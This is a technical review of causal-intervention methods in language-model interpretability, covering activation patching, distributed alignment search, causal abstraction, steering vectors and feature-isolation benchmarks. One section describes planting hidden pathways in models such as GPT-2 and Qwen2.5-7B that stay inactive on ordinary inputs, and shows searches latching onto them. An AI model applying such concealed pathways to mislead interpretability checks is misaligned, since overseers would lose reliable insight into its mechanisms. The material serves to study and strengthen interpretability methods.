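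Changing r changes the output, but the evidence does not support the claim that the network uses r to pass on x, because r and s together contribute nothing on any ordinary input. The two teams agree on most of the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed about 70% of answers with a direction in the activation vector after layer 8, compared with 4% with a direction in the MLP.

### Planting hidden pathways

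In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They could then switch these pathways off and see whether an intervention still worked.

The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

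ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and b is larger than u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all of them, and the model answers as before. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes u·x above b.

Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. In three of them, the units wrote directly to the output, drove one existing neuron, or drove 64. In the fourth and hardest version, the units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual. Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-vector patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and directions from distributed alignment search.

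An intervention counted as successful if the model gave the answer that belonged to the other prompt. If switching the pathways off changed the answer back, the success had come through the wrong mechanism. The study then compared several methods for identifying these cases without switching the pathways off.

The score for each method is its AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In the table, "visible" covers the three versions in which individual units or neurons can leave their natural range, and "in-range" is the hardest version.

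| Task and model | Distance to nearest natural vector | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projecting then clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, GPT-2 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pronouns, Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pronouns, Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pronouns, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
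| Agreement, GPT-2 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, Pythia-1.4B | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Agreement, Pythia-6.9B | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from the natural vectors is mostly worse than guessing at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie closer to the natural distribution, as in the copying network. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a bigger change. Distance does much better, scoring 0.53 to 0.84, at picking out pathway-driven interventions among all interventions, including failures. But researchers draw conclusions from the successes, where distance performs poorly.

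Researchers often defend intervention experiments by showing that edits of similar size elsewhere don't have the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models work out the confidence they report in their answers. In one experiment on Google's Gemma 3, edits at one token position changed the reported confidence but edits at the next position did not, even though both moved the activations about equally far from normal. This is good evidence against general disruption as the explanation, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that depends on that particular position. The study's use of five kinds of intervention helps more to address that possibility, since all five would have to activate the pathway.

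Liu and Chen's own method records the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run. It then repeats the edited run with each of these neurons clamped to its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If the later layers ignore an unnatural part of the edited vector, clamping changes nothing and the method does not flag it.

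The high scores in the "visible" column partly result from the design. When the planted units are new, their natural range is zero, so clamping does almost the same thing as the switch that defines the right answer. The in-range version is the fair test, and simple clamping often does poorly on it. Moving the whole set of neuron values towards nearby natural ones before clamping helps on most of the larger models' tasks. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, though, no method Liu and Chen tried was reliably better than guessing.

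### Searches find the hidden pathways

When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the altered models, it often found the planted pathways instead of the model's own mechanism. With the visible versions on the pronoun task, the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81–100% of successes, depending on the model. On the agreement task, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 76% and was generally higher in the larger models. The search optimises for the desired answer, and nothing in that objective favours the route the model normally uses.

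Even the right direction, found in the unaltered model, can produce the desired answer through the wrong mechanism if a researcher applies it too strongly. When Liu and Chen applied such directions to the altered models at up to four times the normal strength, 31–77% of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the visible pathways.

They also barred the search from using the direction it had found in the unaltered model and the 32 directions in which the activation vectors vary most. If the real signal lies in those directions, the search should fail. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded in 8–26% of cases with the visible pathways, mostly by using those pathways.

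In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in the later layers during the search. This cut the pathways' share of pronoun successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also prevented the search from using the real signal, the penalty made success rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly through the pathways. The penalty can therefore steer a search towards the model's own mechanism if that mechanism is available, but if it isn't, success under the penalty still isn't good evidence that the search has found it.

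### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen couldn't estimate from planted pathways how common natural ones are, so they also applied the clamping test to the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for the right answer on a natural prompt. For ordinary patches and searches, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model or task.

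The restricted search is a harder test because it leaves out the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Pythia-6.9B, the search succeeded in 24–33% of cases on average, depending on the task, when only the largest direction of variation and the previously found direction were excluded. None of those 2,232 successes was suspicious. The real signal probably spans more directions than Liu and Chen excluded, so success in an unexpected direction does not by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

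In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on the agreement task were suspicious, whether one or four directions of variation were forbidden (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All the suspicious successes came from edits at the final token. The neurons involved are also active on ordinary inputs, but the edits pushed them outside their natural ranges. Whole-vector and mean-difference patches at the same place produced no such cases, and ordinary searches produced 2 in 808.

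Liu and Chen call these only candidates for the wrong mechanism. An unmodified model has no switch, and clamping can exaggerate an effect if later layers react to the clamping itself.

The reassuring results for the other models also have limits. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible versions but at most 2.6% in the in-range version. So GPT-2 and Pythia could rely on unusual combinations of ordinary neuron values far more often than 0.8% of the time without the test detecting it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it would miss pathways at other positions or through attention, which moves information between positions. In the two largest models, it checks only every second MLP layer.

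### Real causes that seem to do nothing

A model may use a feature even if removing it has no effect on the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, changing one throw at a time would suggest that neither rock mattered. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

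In another version, an example of *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

Suppose two components of a network, A₁ and A₂, both have the value 1. We can compare three ways of combining them.

| How the output depends on A₁ and A₂ | No ablation | Ablate A₁ | Ablate A₂ | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
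| Output is A₁ + A₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output is A₁ + A₂, but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A₂ counts only if A₁ is zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating one component at a time reveals both causes in the top row and neither in the bottom two rows. Those two rows also have identical outputs, although A₂ contributes in one and is only a backup in the other. Telling them apart requires measuring what A₂ contributes inside the network before and after ablating A₁.

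Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the component that normally produces the effect in a case of preemption. The table shows that this fails if the backup is perfect, but backups in real models usually aren't. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It compares each head's direct contribution to a token's score with the change in that score when the head's output is replaced with its output on another input. If a head contributes 2 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Such compensation occurred for many heads in the later layers, but a small, noticeable loss usually remained.

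Self-repair can also happen without a backup head taking over, when later heads suppress the answer less than usual. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after these three are ablated to two later "negative" heads. These heads normally make copied names less likely, but they do so less strongly when there is less copying to suppress.

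The ablation still isn't fat-handed, because the later heads change only in response to the ablated ones and so lie on the path from them to the output. The experiment correctly measures the total effect, but that effect can be small even when the ablated heads contribute a lot on an ordinary run. To measure their direct contribution, a researcher has to hold the later heads at their original values, just as she would hold Z fixed when two effects cancel.

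Ablating a direction, too, may have no effect only because the same information is available elsewhere, as with grammatical number. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in neural networks, but that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, each usually makes a measurable contribution, as in the top row of the table.

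Mueller also warns that A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an edit may change an intermediate readout that affects the output without changing the output. A study that keeps only components with an effect on the final answer can therefore miss how the network computes its intermediate results. For example, a previous analysis of the small model Pythia-70M had identified a feature for continuing numbered lists, but not what activated it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found earlier features for particular numbers and for increasing sequences.

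To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends both ablating active components and activating inactive ones. In all three rows of the table, if both components start at zero, setting A₁ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. But this puts a value where it doesn't normally occur, which can trigger a hidden pathway. Taking the value from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as the disc shows.

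The alternative is to ablate components together, but a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs, and testing them all would still miss a cause with two backups. Mueller suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time to the ablated set. Even if ablating the whole set changes the output, some of its members may be backups that contribute nothing on ordinary inputs. Such a backup is itself a hidden pathway under Grant and colleagues' definition.

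## When many activation vectors count as one variable

Each value of a readout corresponds to a huge set of activation vectors, and later layers may treat some of them differently. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when it is still correct to treat such a set as one value of one variable. Researchers also use it to ask whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

### Two models and two maps

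Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, with a variable for each neuron. The high-level model is a simpler proposal about what the network does, such as "add the inputs and report the total". Two maps connect them:

- The state map τ takes a complete list of the network's values and returns values for the high-level variables.
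- The intervention map ω takes an edit to the network and returns the corresponding edit to the high-level model. It may leave some edits out.

The high-level model is correct if, for every edit I that ω covers,

τ(the network's values after edit I) = the high-level model's values after edit ω(I).

Editing the network and then translating the result into the simple model's variables gives the same answer as translating the edit and then running the simple model with it.

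Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b, which copy the inputs x₁ and x₂. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, S = x₁ + x₂, and its output is Y = S. The state map adds a and b to get S and leaves the output unchanged. The intervention map turns any edit that sets both neurons into one that sets S to the sum of their new values. We can compare a version of the network that outputs a + b with one that outputs 2a.

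| Edit to (a, b) | Translated edit | Y in the high-level model | Network with output a + b | Network with output 2a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | S = 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | S = 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | S = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

S passes for the first network but fails for the second. A different equation for Y would not make S pass for the second network, because any equation gives a single value of Y for S = 3.

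S fails for the same reason as total cholesterol in the first cholesterol example, because (3, 0) and (0, 3) both realize S = 3 but have different effects. Causal abstraction therefore includes Woodward's realization-independence, at least for the edits that ω covers. It also requires the inputs to determine S as the high-level model describes. All of this applies to directions, because S is √2 times the readout along v = (1/√2, 1/√2).

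Whether S is a correct abstraction can depend on which edits are considered. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input the second network receives. Then 2a equals a + b on all of those inputs, and patching both neurons from one such input into another gives the output that S predicts. Steering along v also gives the predicted output, because it changes a and b by equal amounts. S fails only when an edit makes a and b unequal. The claim that S is a correct abstraction is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies which edits it covers. The narrower her list, the more likely it is that S will predict the wrong output for someone else's edit.

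### Edits that behave like interventions

Pearl's interventions replace a variable's whole equation with a constant, but setting a readout changes only part of what each neuron would have computed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow edits that modify the old equation. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number. Setting the hundreds digit to 7 turns 1,234 into 1,734 and leaves the other digits as the old equation computed them.

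Such edits behave like ordinary interventions on separate variables if edits to different variables give the same result in either order and a second edit to the same variable cancels the effect of the first. Steering doesn't meet the second condition, because adding αv twice moves the readout by 2α.

Clamping has the second property, but it lacks the first when the directions overlap. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.5, 0.866) and h starts at (0, 0), and we set each readout to 1 by moving h along that readout's own direction. Setting r₁ first and r₂ second gives (1.25, 0.433), which raises r₁ to 1.25. The opposite order gives (1, 0.866), which raises r₂ to 1.25. Separate write directions avoid this for two readouts, but not when there are more readouts than dimensions.

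### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Researchers can't try every edit on a real network, so they mostly use *interchange interventions*, a kind of activation patching. They patch activations from a run on a *source* input into a run on a *base* input. They then make the matching swap in the high-level model and check whether it predicts the patched network's answer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons are

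h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. The high-level model has one variable for p and another for q, and we might guess that h₁ plays the role of p.

The base has p = 0, q = 1 and the source has p = 1, q = 1. In the high-level model, copying p from the source changes the answer to "true". In the network, copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the guess is wrong. The weights rotate (p, q) by 20 degrees, so rotating the neurons' values back gives two coordinates that equal p and q exactly. Swapping those coordinates always gives the predicted answer.

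Although the guess is wrong, copying h₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the prediction is "false" for 12 of the pairs.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which the planted-pathway experiments also used, finds one by training:

1. *Rotate.* Run the network on both inputs, take the activation vector at one layer from each run, and multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R. This changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles.
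2. *Swap.* Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
3. *Rotate back.* Multiply by R⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.
4. *Find the label.* Run the high-level model on the base input, with the chosen variable set to its value on the source input. Its answer is the *counterfactual label*.
5. *Train.* Compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
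6. *Score.* The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's answer matches the label.

When k = 1, the first three steps are the same as patching along a single direction v, the first row of R.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. In the network's first layer, the search found coordinates for these two intermediate answers with 100% accuracy on the training pairs, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best. To check whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" merely stored the first object, the researchers searched within them for that object and got 51% accuracy, about what guessing would give.

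A second experiment shows why that last check matters. A language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as one with "taxi" in place of "car". The search found a variable for "the first word entails the second", again with 100% accuracy. But a further search split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. Copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words.

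### Control without an account of the reasoning

Ablation and steering correspond to much less detailed high-level models than these. For an ablation that erases a concept, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a model with an input, an output and a switch for whether the concept has been erased, but no variable for the concept's different values. A successful ablation can therefore indicate that the network uses the concept, but not how it does so.

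The corresponding model for steering would have a dial, α, and an output that varies with it. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that passes this test a "control handle". They distinguish it from a variable that the network uses in its own computation, because v may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut. A researcher could therefore use v to make a model more polite without knowing how the model normally produces polite text. To support the claim that the network itself uses v, Joshi and colleagues would want to see v work on other kinds of input, affect little besides its target, and combine with other interventions as the high-level model predicts.

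### If any map will do, any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the new coordinates can be any reversible function of the activation vector, then every algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that solves the task.

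The proof makes some technical assumptions, which Sutter and colleagues consider realistic. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Different inputs must produce different activation vectors at every layer, and every possible answer must have some activation vector that produces it.

The last two assumptions suggest how such a map can always succeed. After a swap, the coordinates combine pieces of two inputs, and often no ordinary input has that combination. The map can then send it back to whichever activation vector produces the right answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

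The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible nonlinear map, the proposed algorithm matched *untrained* models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start of training. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

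Networks probably store some information nonlinearly, and a search restricted to rotations may miss it. But an unrestricted search can find any algorithm in an untrained network.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an extensive search. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". They tested two candidate algorithms by assigning each one's intermediate steps to neurons. In total, 159 assignments passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

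They also worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. Even one neuron can have several interpretations that fit its activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and "and" if we draw the line at 1.5.

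As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

A language model is very different from a six-neuron XOR network, and richer tasks may allow fewer valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who relies on it should explain why the problem would disappear. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s.

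### Are steering vectors unique?

For a small edit δ to the activation vector, the scores for the next token change by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of slopes. If some nonzero vector δ₀ satisfies Jδ₀ = 0, then steering with v + δ₀ has the same effect as steering with v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes from this that behaviour cannot determine a unique steering vector. The argument is only as accurate as the linear approximation. Because J differs from prompt to prompt, the argument also requires a single δ₀ that satisfies the equation for all prompts, and the paper does not prove that one exists.

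They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly the text showed each trait. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is small by the usual convention. But in a comparison across different kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

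The outputs themselves changed much more, so vectors that were roughly equivalent for the classifiers were not equivalent for the network. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as steering itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was 27% to 53% smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of equal length. However, replacing v with a random vector moves h about 1.41 times as far as adding a perpendicular one, which alone would explain a reduction of about 29%. The reductions in Qwen were 27% to 33%, so there is little sign that Qwen ignores perpendicular directions.

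Finding that many steering vectors have exactly the same effect is not evidence against a single underlying variable. If the output depends only on S = a + b, then adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) to (a, b) has the same effect, because each raises S by 1. Realization-independence requires these edits to be equivalent, so a researcher who believes the network uses S should expect many steering vectors to work equally well. But she cannot conclude that the vector she added is the one the network uses to represent S. She would learn more from edits that have no effect. If the later layers respond only to S, these are exactly the edits that leave S unchanged, such as (1, −1), and she can use them to find the direction that the later layers read.

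### Narrowing the choice

One response to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only simple maps. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. They lean towards that view too, because the accuracy of linear maps followed the models' performance fairly closely during training, but they admit they cannot support this intuition with an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network on the task itself, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task. Researchers never settled the same debate about how complex a probe should be.

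It helps to test the map on new inputs, but these have to differ from the training inputs in something the map could have memorised. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with the same names but failed on sentences with other names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things:

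- the *estimand*, which is the quantity they want to know;
- the *intervention class*, which is the set of edits they have in mind;
- the *equivalence class*, which is the set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart.

For the claim "this direction causes refusal", the estimand could be the change in the refusal rate on a given set of prompts, and the intervention class could be adding αv at layer 16 with α between 0 and 3. If the refusal rate is the only evidence, the equivalence class includes every mechanism that would produce the same change under those edits, so the experiment supports only what all these mechanisms have in common.

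The purpose determines how small the equivalence class needs to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, even if nobody can separate the variables within it, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. Loose wording may explain some of these cases, since the field has no agreed causal meaning for verbs such as "encodes".

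We can sometimes reason about an equivalence class without choosing a member. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It tests whether two networks share an interpretation without having to identify that interpretation. The test makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter to the task, then checks whether the variants' activations resemble the other network's as closely as they resemble the original's. The paper applies this test to hand-built networks that check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. The average score was 0.43 among networks that used various sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting networks and networks that counted.

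### Does there have to be one right answer?

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition into parts. For example, sparse autoencoders with different settings may give one broad feature or several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this as a defect, which assumes that there is one correct list of features. Biologists study organs, cells and ion channels without assuming that only one of these levels is the real mechanism. On this pluralist view, the best decomposition depends on its purpose, so the best one for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

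Causal abstraction fits this view well, because a network can have several correct high-level models. When the output is a + b, "S determines the output" and "a and b determine the output" are both true, and the first leaves out detail that makes no difference. But pluralism doesn't make every description acceptable. When the output is 2a and the researcher allows a and b to vary separately, "S determines the output" is false whatever her purpose.

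The XOR results are harder to reconcile with pluralism because the competing explanations have the same purpose and level of detail. Méloux and colleagues compare these explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They consider it reasonable to care only about prediction and control, and in that case it may not matter that several explanations work. This will be less satisfying to someone who wants to know which steps the network actually goes through.

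Further experiments can eliminate some of the candidates. Suppose one explanation is that the adding neuron represents "or" and that the later layers use nothing else about it. Then activations of 1 and 2 both count as "true", and changing the neuron from 1 to 2 while holding the rest of its layer fixed should not affect the output. If another explanation is the same but with "and" in place of "or", then 0 and 1 both count as "false", and changing the neuron from 0 to 1 in the same way should not affect the output. If both changes affect the output, the later layers are using the sum itself, and both explanations are wrong.

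## How well features can be changed one at a time

Researchers can check for side effects by editing a network, then testing both the property they meant to change and properties they meant to leave alone. Several groups have done this, mostly on small open models, and their edits often change more than the target.

### Two scores for each edit

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a test that later benchmarks reuse. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

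Suppose a researcher thinks she has found the part of the activation vector where Llama2-7B stores a city's continent. She saves that part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" and patches it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If she is right, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". She then makes the same patch in a run on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". This gives two scores:

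- *Cause* is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the model gives the other city's answer.
- *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share of questions about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with Cause near 0% and Iso near 100%. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 50%, with Cause near 100% and Iso near 0%. So only scores well above 50% are evidence that an edit isolates anything.

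On entities the methods had not trained on, such as cities and verbs, sparse autoencoders scored 48.6% and distributed alignment search scored 56.5%. The autoencoder's edits to cities left other attributes alone (82% Iso) largely because they had little effect even on the attribute they targeted (24% Cause). The best method, at 60.1%, was a version of distributed alignment search that trains for Iso and Cause together. It reached 65.6% on new prompts about familiar entities. Its edits replaced about 4% of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 160, rather than a single direction.

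The overall score hides a trade-off between Cause and Iso, which the results on new entities show.

| Attribute edited | Trained for Cause only: Cause | Iso | Trained for both: Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| City's country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| City's language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Verb's past tense | 92% | 12% | 1% | 88% |

In each row, training for both scores protects the other attributes but makes the edit less likely to change its target. This effect is most extreme for a verb's past tense, where the other attributes are the verb's definition, pronunciation and third-person form. The search trained for both scores changes almost nothing about the verb and scores 45% overall, while the other search changes almost everything and scores 52%. Perhaps the model doesn't represent the past tense separately from the rest of the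 verb, so a search for the past tense finds the whole verb.

### Attributes that cannot vary freely

A perfect score may not be desirable for country and continent. As Huang and colleagues note, a city's country entails its continent. Paris can't move to Asia and stay in France, or move to Japan and stay in Europe. Given where the countries are, the two attributes therefore fail Woodward's condition of independent fixability, and a better method for finding features can't change this.

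The model's *answers* about country and continent can still conflict, because a model can say that Paris is in France and also in Asia. The high Iso scores in the right-hand column suggest that edits often produce such combinations, which is useful evidence that the two answers don't always change together. But a model that believed Paris was in Japan and reasoned correctly would say that Paris was in Asia, and Huang and colleagues' scoring would count that as a failure of isolation. An edit that changed the country, changed the continent to match and left the other four attributes alone would have an Iso of at most 80% whenever the two cities were on different continents.

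Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on how the continent changed. If the model computes the continent from the country, the change in continent lies on the path from the target, and M2 and M4 allow it. If the patch copied Tokyo's continent along with its country, the edit is fat-handed for any outcome that the continent affects. Iso is low in both cases, so a low score doesn't distinguish them.

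A city outside its country's usual continent could help show whether a patch carries only the country or the continent too. Honolulu is in the United States but is usually counted as part of Oceania. Suppose a model has learned this, and a researcher patches Honolulu's country into a run on Paris. If the model then places Paris in North America, it probably inferred the continent from the new country. If it places Paris in Oceania, the patch probably carried the continent too.

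Other pairs of attributes are hard to separate for reasons unrelated to meaning. All five supervised methods had trouble changing latitude and longitude independently, even though any latitude can go with any longitude. They also had trouble separating country from language. These failures could come from the network or from the methods. The layer also matters. For the country edits trained on both scores, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

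### Better scores, and what they might mean

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeated the test for a city's continent, country and language on newer models. The answer should change for the half of the questions that concern the edited attribute and stay the same for the rest, which concern another attribute. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

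| What the method patches | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected entries of the vector | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Directions from a search with an added nonlinearity | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

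Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector's own entries, although people train them to find more meaningful units. Country has the lowest average in every row except the first, where it ties with language. This is roughly what we'd expect if changing the country also tends to change the continent and language.

The last row comes from a later competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. They warn that a flexible search may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Sutter and colleagues had shown an extreme case of this, in which a nonlinear map matched an algorithm to untrained networks. The improvement of about ten points could therefore mean that the search isolates the model's variables better, or that it does some of the computation itself.

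A high score also needs to be compared with the score from patching the whole vector. On multiple-choice questions, patching the whole vector at the best layer changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time in both Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Matching that score with a single direction at the same layer would not show that the direction separates the answer from anything else.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. The benchmark includes a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Distributed alignment search averaged 31% on it in Gemma, which was no better than chance, and 54% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly.

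### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Steering can have side effects too. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for about 380,000 of these sentences.

The correlations looked promising because most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over several latents. The researchers then set the latent that correlated best with each concept to five times its highest recorded value, and used probes at the last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

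*Selectivity* is the size of the change in the target concept divided by the total size of the changes in the others. At a selectivity of 0.5, the unwanted changes add up to twice the wanted one. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in its training data. The best single latent reached 1.29.

These numbers look worse than they are because the total covers up to nine values of other concepts, such as "past tense" and "science". If there are eight such values and selectivity is 0.5, each moves on average a quarter as much as the target. That is still a sizeable side effect, and it did not show up in the correlations.

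The researchers also steered with two latents at once. The resulting change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each latent alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect prediction). So the side effects come from each latent moving several concepts by itself, as we would expect from overlapping directions, and not from interactions between latents.

This makes it easier to correct for the side effects. Suppose latent A raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1, while latent B raises science by 2 and sentiment by 1. Steering by twice A and minus one times B changes

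sentiment by 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and science by 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

This assumes that a researcher can push B down and that each effect is proportional to the strength of the edit, which doesn't follow from additivity. It also requires her to have measured science.

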